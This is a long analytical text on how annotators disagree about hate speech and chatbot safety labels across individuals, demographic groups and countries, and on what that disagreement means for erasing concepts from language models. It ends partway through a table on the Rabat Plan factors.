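An invented post claims, in polite language, that followers of a certain religion make bad neighbours. Ana and Cleo label it hateful, but Ben doesn't. The table shows what a model might output for this post under each method, using made-up numbers.

| Method | Output for the post |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hateful |
| Soft label | 67% hateful, 33% not |
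| One head per annotator | Chance of "hateful": Ana 0.9, Ben 0.2, Cleo 0.8 |
| Annotator embeddings | The same three predictions, plus 0.4 for Dana, who labelled only a few other posts |
| Jury learning | Hateful by 8 votes to 4 with one jury, not hateful by 7 to 5 with another |

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the model learns to predict these shares. The label records how divided the annotators were but not who disagreed. Erasing a soft label is the same as erasing the averaged label in the two-group calculation, so it can leave part of each group's concept readable.

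The other methods keep track of who said what. With one head per annotator, a shared network turns the text into a list of numbers $h$, and a small separate output layer (the head) turns $h$ into a prediction for each person. This is impractical with thousands of annotators who have each labelled a few posts. Embedding methods instead use a single output layer and give it a second list of numbers, $e_j$, which represents annotator $j$ and which the model learns from that person's labels:

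$$p(y_{ij}\mid h_i, e_j).$$

People who label alike end up with similar lists, so the model can make a reasonable guess at Dana's other labels from a handful of them. Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on the same idea in 2022. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model predicts individual votes from the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics, and its user chooses who sits on the jury. The user therefore has to state whose judgment counts, whereas with a majority vote that depends on who happened to be recruited.

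Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, tested soft labels on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. They measured macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. A model trained on majority votes scored 48.6, and the same model trained on soft labels scored 72.3, though accuracy hardly changed (91.5% against 91.7%). About 91% of the posts are harmless by majority vote, so a program that calls every post harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 48. The majority-vote model had therefore learned almost nothing about hate speech, and a better-trained one might have closed much of the gap. On a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, soft labels lowered the same model's score from 61.2 to 49.0. Soft labels are meant to bring a model's predictions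 closer to the annotators' actual split, and they did so on both datasets.

### Annotator Policy Models

An embedding may predict Ben's answers well, but nobody can tell from its numbers what he objects to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed Annotator Policy Models to show what each annotator objects to. They studied whether chatbot answers are safe, which is a broader question than hate speech, but the method works for any yes-or-no label.

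They first built a vocabulary of concepts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers with safety labels. They had the language model GPT-4o list the words and phrases in each text that bear on its safety. They then removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining phrases into clusters, and had GPT-4o name each cluster. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts.

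Next they recorded which concepts occur in which texts. They scored each text's similarity to each concept with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning near each other. They then set the strongest matches, about ten per text, to 1 and the rest to 0. This gave a matrix $C$ with a row for each text and a column for each of the 483 concepts. Every annotator's model uses the same matrix, so any difference between two models must come from how the two annotators labelled the texts.

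For each annotator, Oesterling and colleagues then fitted one of two simple models. The non-negative logistic regression is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{c} w_c x_c\Big), \qquad w_c \ge 0,$$

where $x_c$ is 1 if concept $c$ is present and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability. The weights can't be negative, so a text counts as safe until enough concepts push it over the threshold. When GPT-4o itself acted as the annotator, for example, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "instruction" 0.27. An answer containing both has about five times the odds of an unsafe label as one containing neither, other things being equal. The alternative is a set of rules, any one of which is enough to make a text unsafe. For GPT-4o these included "weaponry" on its own, and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

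Restricting the model to positive weights stops it from learning spurious rules, such as that a text is safe because it mentions food. The restriction is less suitable for hate speech, where some features make a text more acceptable. An annotator may accept a slur when the post quotes it to condemn it, or when the speaker belongs to the targeted group. The rule model can represent such exceptions only if the vocabulary has a separate concept for hostile use, and the regression can represent them only awkwardly.

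Oesterling and colleagues also intend the concepts to be facts about the text that need no interpretation, but the vocabulary includes "offensive content", "discrimination" and "harm". On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, "offensive content" had the largest weight for GPT-4o. An analysis of hate speech like this would explain people's judgments of offensiveness partly by an embedding model's rating of offensiveness, and it would hide any disagreement about what is offensive.

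### How well the policy models work

The main accuracy tests used five language models as annotators. On BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, the regressions matched their annotators on 73% to 82% of new texts, and on WildGuardMix on 74% to 79%. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, which holds for three of the five annotators on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. On the datasets' original human labels, accuracy was 90% for BeaverTails and 76% for WildGuardMix. On BeaverTails, the rule models caught only 47% to 78% of the answers that the language models had labelled unsafe.

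Pairs of these annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails texts, so a policy model differs from its own annotator about as often as two annotators differ, or more often. Comparing two policy models can still be useful, because they may make the same mistakes, which then cancel out. But small differences between them could easily come from the models' errors rather than the annotators' judgments.

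Large differences between annotators do show up in their policy models. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when playing an annotator called Alice, and drugs as safe when playing Bob. Alice's policy model relied on drug concepts and not on weapons, and Bob's did the reverse. In another test, GPT-4o made small edits to unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had used to label them unsafe. The annotator and the policy model agreed on most of the edited texts, which suggests that many of the concepts influenced the labels. However, some edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

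### What annotators objected to in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 annotators judged all 350, which makes DICES unusually good for comparing individuals. Experts supplied a reference label for each conversation. A new vocabulary of concepts described the behaviour of both the user and the chatbot, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question".

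The analysis compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, and looked for rules that only the annotator had. Three patterns stood out:

- Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user was hostile and the chatbot answered harmlessly, although the task was to judge only the chatbot.
- Some flagged answers that changed the subject when, in their view, the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user.
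- Some flagged follow-up questions on harmful topics, apparently because these invite the user to continue.

The team also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators more often accepted it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators objected, but those with less education did not.

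Most groups had rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's model so that it covers every group's concerns. But the added rules can only make the model label more conversations unsafe, so they give each group a veto, as stacking labels does in erasure.

### Three sources of disagreement, and what to remove

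Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement among annotators to three sources. If annotators fail to follow the task, they need better training and quality control. If the policy is ambiguous, it needs clearer wording. If annotators hold different values, people need to deliberate about whose view to follow. Someone who wants to remove a concept from a model should also treat these sources differently, which a majority vote doesn't do.

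Errors should not shape the removed concept, but some kinds of error do much more damage than others. Suppose annotators flip a fraction $e$ of their yes-or-no labels purely at random. If $Z$ is the intended label and $\tilde Z$ the recorded one, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,\tilde Z) = (1-2e)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

Random mistakes shrink the covariance but don't change its direction. LEACE depends only on the direction, so with enough data the edit is the same as it would be without the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time when asked again. For yes-or-no labels, that would correspond to randomly flipping about 15% of the labels, which shrinks the covariance to about 70% of its size. A researcher would then need roughly twice as many labels to estimate the direction equally well.

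Systematic labeling errors change the direction that the eraser removes. If some DICES annotators judge the user along with the chatbot, their "unsafe" labels partly reflect the user's hostility. An eraser fitted to those labels would remove some of the model's information about whether a user is hostile, which a chatbot needs to respond sensibly. Researchers should find such labels and drop or redo them before fitting anything.

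If the policy is ambiguous, the researcher should settle the definition first. For example, if the guidelines don't mention quotation, annotators have to decide for themselves whether a news report containing a slur is hateful, and the fitted direction will reflect their mix of answers. Adding a sentence to the guidelines and relabelling the affected texts could fix this.

A clearer definition can't resolve disagreements that come from differing values, because annotators may understand the definition perfectly and still reject it. The researcher then has to choose whose labels define the concept to be removed, and should disclose that choice.

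Ambiguity and differing values are hard to tell apart, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a policy that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but making it precise means choosing one understanding of freedom or equality over another. In their own findings, they class the complaint about changing the subject as ambiguity when individual annotators make it, but present Millennials' objection to much the same behaviour in the flat-Earth conversation as a difference in values. Similarly, writing a rule about quoted slurs settles a dispute between people who care most about the speaker's intent and people who care most about the effect on the reader.

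A policy model shows which features correlate with an annotator's labels, but not why, so it can't show whether an apparent error is really a mistake. Someone who flags a polite answer to a racist user may have misread the instructions, or may think that politeness condones racism. One could explain the instructions again and ask for new labels. If the annotator still disagrees, the disagreement is more likely to come from values, though the annotator may still misunderstand the instructions.

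### Who the models predict well

Fitting a separate eraser for each annotator takes more labels than most annotators have supplied. A perspectivist model could predict the missing labels, but this is riskier if it predicts unusual annotators' labels less accurately than those of typical annotators.

Algorithms that predict each annotator's judgment seem to be less accurate for annotators who disagree more with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Gab posts. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people rated the same text differently, and compared that rate with the algorithms' error on the annotator's held-out ratings. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the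 squared width of the scale. Error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of that size would turn a typical miss of 25 points into one of about 30.

The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. Collecting more labels from dissenters might therefore not help much, although the study compared different annotators rather than varying how many labels each one supplied. Some of the annotators who disagree most are probably careless, and no algorithm can predict random answers, so the result can't show how much worse the algorithms do on people with a consistent minority view. But if the algorithms do worse on such people at all, and the algorithms' guesses lean toward the common answer, filling in missing labels would make the minority's concept look more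 like the majority's than it is. An eraser fitted to the filled-in labels would then leave more of the minority's real concept in the model.

### Demographics as a substitute for individual labels

A simpler option is to predict people's labels from their age, gender, race and education. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including offensiveness and the DICES conversations. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's demographics, or from the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

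For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographics helped a little and the annotator's identifying number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. To explain the discrepancy, Orlikowski and colleagues looked at how common each demographic profile was. The gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, whose profiles therefore identified them as individuals. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had learned how particular people rate, but very little about how their groups rate. Groups can still differ on average, as they do in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, but their members vary so widely that knowing a person's group does little to predict that person's ratings.

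Researchers also prompt a language model, without training it, to answer as a member of a particular group would, such as a Black woman. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 models rating politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They scored how closely the model's distribution of ratings matched the group's, from 0 (opposite extremes) to 1 (identical). With no demographic profile in the prompt, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best overall.

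Adding a profile worsened the match with some groups. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of its ratings one step further from the annotators' ratings on a five-point scale. Black annotators' average rating was 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile exaggerated this difference, raising the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average rating was almost the same as the overall average, but the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Models without instruction tuning did not show this pattern, and on average a profile improved their match with every group.

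Longer profiles don't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five models on five tasks, measuring agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, the best result came from Mistral with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, which raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. Using all eight attributes was never the best choice. The comparison somewhat favours short profiles, because there are 28 pairs and 56 triples of attributes but only one full set, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. On offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no profile at all.

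Language models do better when the aim is to estimate a broad group's average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, had models estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and checked the estimates against labels from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This is useful when money is short, but an average of so few labels is imprecise. If 40% of a group find a comment toxic, the average of four members' yes-or-no answers typically misses that figure by about 24 percentage points. On DICES, the estimates got worse as groups became more specific, and were generally worse for less common groups. An estimated average also doesn't show how a group's members disagree among themselves.

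### The objection that racism is not a matter of perspective

All these methods try to reproduce annotators' judgments, but some critics doubt that every judgment should be reproduced. In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argue that treating each annotator's view as valid works for tasks such as deciding whether a review sounds positive, but not for deciding whether a text is racist or sexist. Otherwise a sexist annotator's opinion about sexism would count as much as anyone's.

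Cercas Curry and colleagues base this on a distinction between offence and hate. Offence is a personal reaction, and only the person who has it can report it. Racism and sexism rest on stereotypes, which a whole culture shares and which researchers can catalogue. A text therefore either contains such a stereotype or doesn't, relative to a time and place, even if some readers aren't offended or have reasons not to admit it. On this view, annotators disagree about sexism partly because some are better at recognising it. The paper cites a finding that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. It recommends asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype, recording offence separately, and recruiting people with expertise or relevant lived experience.

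Perspectivists can fairly reply to part of this that they don't have to consider all views equally correct, only to hold that researchers should record them. Xu and Jurgens object to majority voting partly because real experts may be outnumbered, and Muscato and colleagues because it underrepresents minority perspectives. Researchers can give more weight to people with lived experience only if the dataset records who gave each label, and jury learning is one way to apply that weighting. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that belonging to the targeted group is not always enough to recognise an attack on it. This is a fair criticism of choosing jurors by demographics alone, but jurors could also be chosen for their expertise.

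The objection is strongest against using the whole spread of opinion as the target. There is no reason for a removal method to give weight to the ratings of people who find harmless posts in African American English racist, for example. Hate speech can be a contested concept without everyone being right about it, just as the supporters in Gallie's championship all think the others are mistaken.

But the proposed test is also open to dispute. Cercas Curry and colleagues count subtle and even flattering stereotypes, such as the claim that women need protection, which many people would call sexist but not hate speech. Asking whether a text refers to a stereotype would also flag posts that mention one to criticise it. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that cultural norms have unclear boundaries, and that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators with the right background for every text.

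Their advice to label offence and stereotypes separately is useful for concept removal even if one rejects the philosophy. A direction fitted to a single label for both mixes them in unknown proportions. Separate labels let a researcher erase the trace of the stereotype label, check how much of the offence label's trace remains, and tell users which of the two was meant to be removed.

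## The same posts labelled in five countries

Most of the studies so far drew their annotators from the United States. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. Their dataset, CREHate, has labels from 1,061 annotators. An existing, largely American collection supplied 980 of the posts. The team gathered the other 600 from Reddit and from comments on YouTube news videos, 150 from each of the four other countries, by searching for group names and hostile keywords that residents had supplied.

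All the annotators read the same definition of hate speech, based on the United Nations' definition. It covers offensive statements that attack people for an inherent characteristic, such as gender, race or religion. They were also told to label from their own cultural perspective and to imagine how people of their nationality would see the post, so the labels partly reflect what annotators believe their compatriots think. Five people from each country labelled each post, and their majority vote became the country's label.

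### How much depends on the country

All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, with the lowest agreement between Singapore and South Africa (74.0%) and the highest between Australia and Britain (83.7%).

Much of this disagreement would arise without any national differences, because the majority vote of five people depends on which five are chosen. To measure this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country, and compared their majority votes. The random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, and pairs of countries disagreed on 21.2%. On average, dividing annotators by country adds only about two percentage points of disagreement. For Singapore and South Africa it adds about seven, far more than chance would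 produce.

Eight of the ten pairs of countries also differed significantly on a McNemar test, which compares the number of posts that only one country's annotators called hateful with the number that only the other country's did. The result shows that some countries' annotators were stricter than others', but not whether they objected to different things.

Country is also confounded with other differences between the annotators. The team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through a platform called Tictag, and everyone else through Prolific. Only 3% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 73% of the South Africans. A country's majority label also may not reflect a widely shared view. In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) compared individual annotators in the same dataset and found that pairs of Singaporeans agreed less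 often than pairs made up of a Singaporean and an American.

Lee and colleagues also looked into why annotators disagreed. Two of them read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely cause. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3%, with sarcasm the most common form, and subjectivity for 37.5%, mainly "personal bias" and swearing. But nobody asked the annotators why they chose their labels. The researchers inferred personal bias when a post was about a divisive topic such as party politics.

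### Ignorance, different norms and absent targets

Annotators may label a post "not hateful" even though it contains an insult used in another country. They may not know the word, they may know it and find the post acceptable, or the word may be familiar but not used against anyone where they live.

Ignorance probably explains one disagreement in CREHate. The post is a racist joke that makes sense only to someone who knows that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Most annotators in every country except South Africa called it hateful. The South African annotators may not have known about Harlem. Indifference to anti-Black racism is an unlikely explanation, since 77% of them were Black.

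Another post complains that Malays in Singapore have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British majorities called it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not. Singaporeans know who Malays are, so they probably judged the post by a different standard. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslim, but only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were, so the Singaporean label is mostly the opinion of people the post isn't about.

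Some words don't target anyone locally. Filipinos use "Pinoy" as an ordinary word for themselves, but Lee and colleagues list it among the keywords particular to their Singaporean posts. A reader in Manila might see no hostility in a post that uses it, even if they understand the word and have the same standards as a reader in Singapore.

One could tell the three apart by explaining the term and its local use to the annotators and then asking them again.

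| Reason for the label "not hateful" | Likely answer after the explanation | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator doesn't know the term | Hateful | Correct it |
| Annotator judges the post differently | Still not hateful | Keep it, and decide whose norms to apply |
| Term targets nobody locally | Hateful there, harmless here | Record which place the label applies to |

Each of CREHate's annotators gave only one label per post, and the instructions didn't say whether to imagine the post appearing in its country of origin or in the annotator's own. An annotator who thought a post would be hateful in its country of origin but harmless in their own could have chosen either label.

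Annotators could answer "I don't know", but how often they did so is a poor measure of ignorance. On the South African posts, Australians chose it 14.0% of the time and South Africans 4.3%, as one would expect. But Americans chose it only 3.4% of the time, less often than the South Africans. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Americans, all highly experienced Mechanical Turk workers, avoided the option. The team had also warned in the instructions that it might reject the work of people who used it repeatedly. So some of the American labels on these posts are probably guesses.

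### Offensiveness and moral values in eight regions

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) covered more of the world in *D3CODE* but asked about offensive language, a broader category than hate speech. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments. At least three people from each region rated each comment. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest relied on their own. Everyone also completed a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

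Here too, the people who most often said they didn't understand a comment were probably not those who understood least. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. People in China are unlikely to have understood English comments better than people in the United States did. Davani and colleagues dropped the answers in which participants said they didn't understand from their other analyses.

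People from the same region agreed only slightly more than people from different regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement with people from other regions from 0.09 to 0.11. Agreement was low partly because the team deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier annotators.

Davani and colleagues then sorted the participants into six clusters by their moral values. In one cluster, members agreed with each other 1.46 times as much as with outsiders, a higher ratio than in any region. In another, the ratio was 0.75, so members agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, but these figures only partly support it. Moral values and region are also hard to separate, because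 the people who endorsed all six values most strongly came mainly from the Indian, Arab and Sub-Saharan African regions.

Comments that mentioned social groups divided the regions most. One complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. This split doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western norms. Raters may have been offended for opposite reasons, some by the hostility to transgender people and others by the subject itself. Chance may also explain part of the split, because each region had only a few raters and Davani and colleagues chose this comment for being among the most divisive of thousands.

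### A dataset built in Indonesia

English comments contain little of the abuse that circulates in other languages. For *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) collected Indonesian posts and articles from around the 2024 presidential election. They consulted groups that had been targets of hate speech in earlier elections, including Chinese Indonesians, Christians, Shia and Ahmadiyya Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities. These groups helped compile search keywords and proposed annotators. Nineteen people labelled 43,692 texts, and the dataset keeps each person's labels separate. In an earlier Indonesian dataset, described in *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), three students labelled tweets about an election for governor of Jakarta, and the final collection kept only the 713 on which all three agreed.

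Susanto and colleagues adopted the definition of Indonesia's National Human Rights Commission, which covers communication motivated by hatred of people's identities and intended to incite violence, death or social unrest. CREHate's definition requires no such intent, so a contemptuous joke could count as hate speech under it but not under the commission's. But the Indonesian annotators used a single label for hate speech and toxicity. They marked 6,894 texts as toxic, and only 2,837 of these as threats or incitement to violence. An eraser fitted to the toxicity label would therefore remove much that the commission's definition seems to leave out.

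Local annotators don't all have the same local knowledge. Classifiers trained on Muslim annotators' labels did better on texts about Shia and Ahmadiyya Muslims, while one trained on non-Muslims' labels did better on texts about Chinese Indonesians and LGBTQ+ people. Susanto and colleagues suggest that people agree more when they are familiar with the group being discussed.

### Which country's labels the models matched

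Lee and colleagues asked five language models from 2022 and 2023 whether each CREHate post was hateful. GPT-4 was the most accurate, matching the American labels best (80.6%) and the Singaporean ones worst (74.7%). Of the other four, OPT also matched the American labels best, while GPT-3.5, Orca 2 and Flan-T5 matched the British ones best, although some of these differences were tiny. Singaporean annotators agreed with one another less than Americans did, so their majority labels are noisier and harder to predict. But noise probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4's gap, which remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore). Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its match with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%.

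These models are long out of date. In Cai and Zafarani's test, GPT-5 predicted individual annotators' labels with 71.1% accuracy, while much smaller models trained on the dataset reached about 76%. Predicting individual labels is harder than predicting a country's majority label, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-4's, and Cai and Zafarani don't break them down by country. Knowing an annotator's background helped only a little. Their own model, which represents combinations of attributes such as nationality and religion, reached 77.4%, and removing that representation lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

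Research on cultural values has found a similar tilt toward the United States. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models from several countries matched American survey answers best, by a wide margin. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) found that such results change with question format, and that prompting a model to represent a particular culture has erratic effects. Lee and colleagues reduced the format problem by averaging over ten versions of their prompt.

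### What a direction inherits from its annotators' country

A concept direction reflects whatever led annotators to label some texts hateful and others not. If they don't recognise a slur, they label posts containing it "not hateful". An eraser fitted to their labels may then leave information about the slur in the model, and a test that uses the same labels won't detect it.

Majority voting makes this worse. Suppose one foreign annotator in five knows a certain slur, and the others label posts containing it harmless. In a random group of five, the chance that at least three know the word is

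$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k}\approx 0.06.$$

So 20% of the annotators recognise the slur, but only 6% of the posts containing it get the label "hateful". Adding more annotators from the same country would lower the 6% further.

Foreign labels can also make an eraser remove too much. An eraser fitted to the Australian or British labels would treat the complaint about Malays as an example of what to remove, although most of the Singaporean annotators did not label it as hate speech. Whether this is a mistake depends on whose norms should govern the model in Singapore. Explaining the local facts to the Australian annotators would not settle that question.

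Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each country's labels, though they did not fit erasers. On new posts, pairs of these classifiers agreed 82.1% of the time on average. They agreed on 85.7% of the posts from the largely American collection but only 76.4% of those gathered in the other four countries. Some of this disagreement is probably noise from training, since each classifier learned from only about 1,100 posts. Still, the choice of country seems to matter most for posts with local content.

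*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) used a language model to label 1.76 million Singaporean comments in English, Chinese and Malay. The three language communities differed more in whom they attacked than in how or why. If this holds elsewhere, a direction learned in one country may capture the manner of hateful posts in another country better than their targets. Different models agreed poorly on which comments were hateful (a kappa of at most about 0.42), so the study's conclusions concern relative patterns, not the total amount of hate.

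Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, argue that definitions of hate speech follow the norms of the place where they are written, and that researchers should state the geographical and cultural context in which their data and models are valid. The same advice applies to erasers. Reporting that an eraser removed "hate speech as labelled by British adults on Prolific in 2023" would be more informative than reporting that it removed hate speech.

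### Erasing "political" content

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, applied LEACE to another concept that people in different countries define differently. They wanted to know whether models refuse some requests because the requests are harmful or only because they are politically sensitive. They studied seven models by American, Chinese and French developers, but tried erasure on only two of them, OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and American. They also tried it on two guard models, which screen prompts for safety. The experiment therefore can't show whether erasure works differently on models from different countries.

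To define "political", they contrasted two sets of 150 prompts. The political set was a random sample from a collection of 3,600. Half of that collection came from tweets removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and half from an online list of topics sensitive in China. A language model turned the tweets into explicit requests and adapted the Chinese topics to other countries. The non-political set came from a website's list of taboos around the world, which the team processed similarly.

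After erasure, Llama completely refused 14.9% of the political prompts, down from 63.1%, and OLMo completely refused 9.4%, down from 21.0%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political context. Of the two guard models, LlamaGuard 3 stopped working and PromptGuard hardly changed.

The collapse of LlamaGuard suggests another explanation, that the edit damaged the models more generally. The refusal rate excludes irrelevant or nonsensical answers, and Yadav and colleagues don't report how many of these the edited models gave. If Llama often produced nonsense after the edit, the 14.9% describes only its remaining answers. Two useful controls would be to repeat the edit with the "political" labels shuffled at random, and to check whether the edited model also refuses fewer harmful requests unrelated to politics.

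The team's check on the erasure also establishes little. A linear classifier could tell the two sets apart with 100% accuracy before the edit, and with 46% accuracy for OLMo and 35% for Llama afterwards. But these models' activations have 4,096 entries, and with only 300 prompts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. The 100% therefore means little unless the team measured it on new prompts. Yadav and colleagues count any score at or below 50% as a success, but reversing the answers of the classifier that scored 35% on Llama would give 65% accuracy.

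Each of the 300 prompts was labelled according to the list it came from, without an annotator judging whether it was political. The definition of "political" therefore combines the decisions of the governments and the platform that removed the tweets, the person who compiled the Chinese list, and the website that listed the taboos. Some of the tweets had only broken the platform's own rules and may not have been political. A subject that is only taboo in one country, such as homosexuality or blasphemy, can be a central political issue in another. The direction may also reflect simpler differences between the lists, such as how often the prompts name a country or a head of state.

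## One statement under German law, American law and platform rules

A post on German social media refers to ethnic Germans by a derogatory nickname, calls them a subhuman race, and says that they deserve to be wiped out and replaced. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) concludes that the post does not break the main German law against incitement to hatred, and American law protects it for a different reason. Both results depend partly on circumstances outside the post, such as the target's position in society and what the audience is likely to do. A method that uses only the text of posts cannot take those circumstances into account.

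### The elements of section 130

Section 130(1) no. 1 of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with between three months and five years in prison. Lawyers break such a provision into elements, each of which is a separate yes-or-no question. Von Cossel arranges them as a tree:

- **The offence** (requires all three branches)
  - **An attacking action** (either is enough)
    - inciting hatred
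    - calling for violent or arbitrary measures
  - **A protected target** (any one is enough)
    - a national, racial, religious or ethnic group
    - a section of the population
    - an individual, because of belonging to such a group or section
  - **Suitability to disturb the public peace**

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the tree is the formula

$$(\text{hatred} \lor \text{violence}) \land (\text{group} \lor \text{section} \lor \text{individual}) \land \text{suitability}.$$

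The post calls for violence, so it contains an attacking action. It also has a protected target, because Germans are a national group. Von Cossel adds that they count as a section of the population, since about a tenth of the people living in Germany are not German. But the formula requires every branch, and the post fails the third, disturbance of the public peace. Ethnic Germans are the majority, so in von Cossel's view the post doesn't expose them to the realistic threat of exclusion that this branch requires.

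That last step is open to dispute, and von Cossel presents the post as a contested boundary case. If an attack on the majority could never disturb the public peace, there would be little point in counting the majority as a protected target. A court might decide differently if an armed group handed out leaflets with the same words in a neighbourhood where few ethnic Germans live. In a country where ethnic Germans are a small minority, the argument from their majority status would not apply.

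### American law

American law has no general exception for hate speech. In *Volokh v. James* (2023), a case about a New York statute, the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York opened its decision with a passage stating that speech demeaning people for their race or religion is hateful, but that the law protects the freedom to express it.

The government may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The U.S. Supreme Court set this test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally about taking revenge.

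The post about ethnic Germans advocates violence in general terms, but names no time, place or victim. Nothing suggests that its readers were about to attack anyone, so it would almost certainly be protected. If someone shouted the same words to an angry crowd outside a German family's house, a prosecutor could argue that the speech met every part of the test. American law also allows punishment for threats, but a threat has to express a serious intention to commit violence, and the person who wrote the post stated only what a group deserves.

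The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform may delete the post even though no American prosecutor could charge its author.

### European and United Nations standards

The European Union's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, adopted in 2008, requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against their members. The post seems to fit this description. However, each state may restrict the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The German condition about the public peace resembles the first restriction. A state that adopted only the second could convict the post's author, because the post is plainly abusive, so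 two states could implement the same decision and reach opposite verdicts.

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, which a series of expert meetings produced in 2012, addresses this duty. It sets a high threshold for treating speech as a crime and lists six factors to consider.

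| Factor | What a court should ask | Can one tell from the post alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What was the social and political situation? | No |
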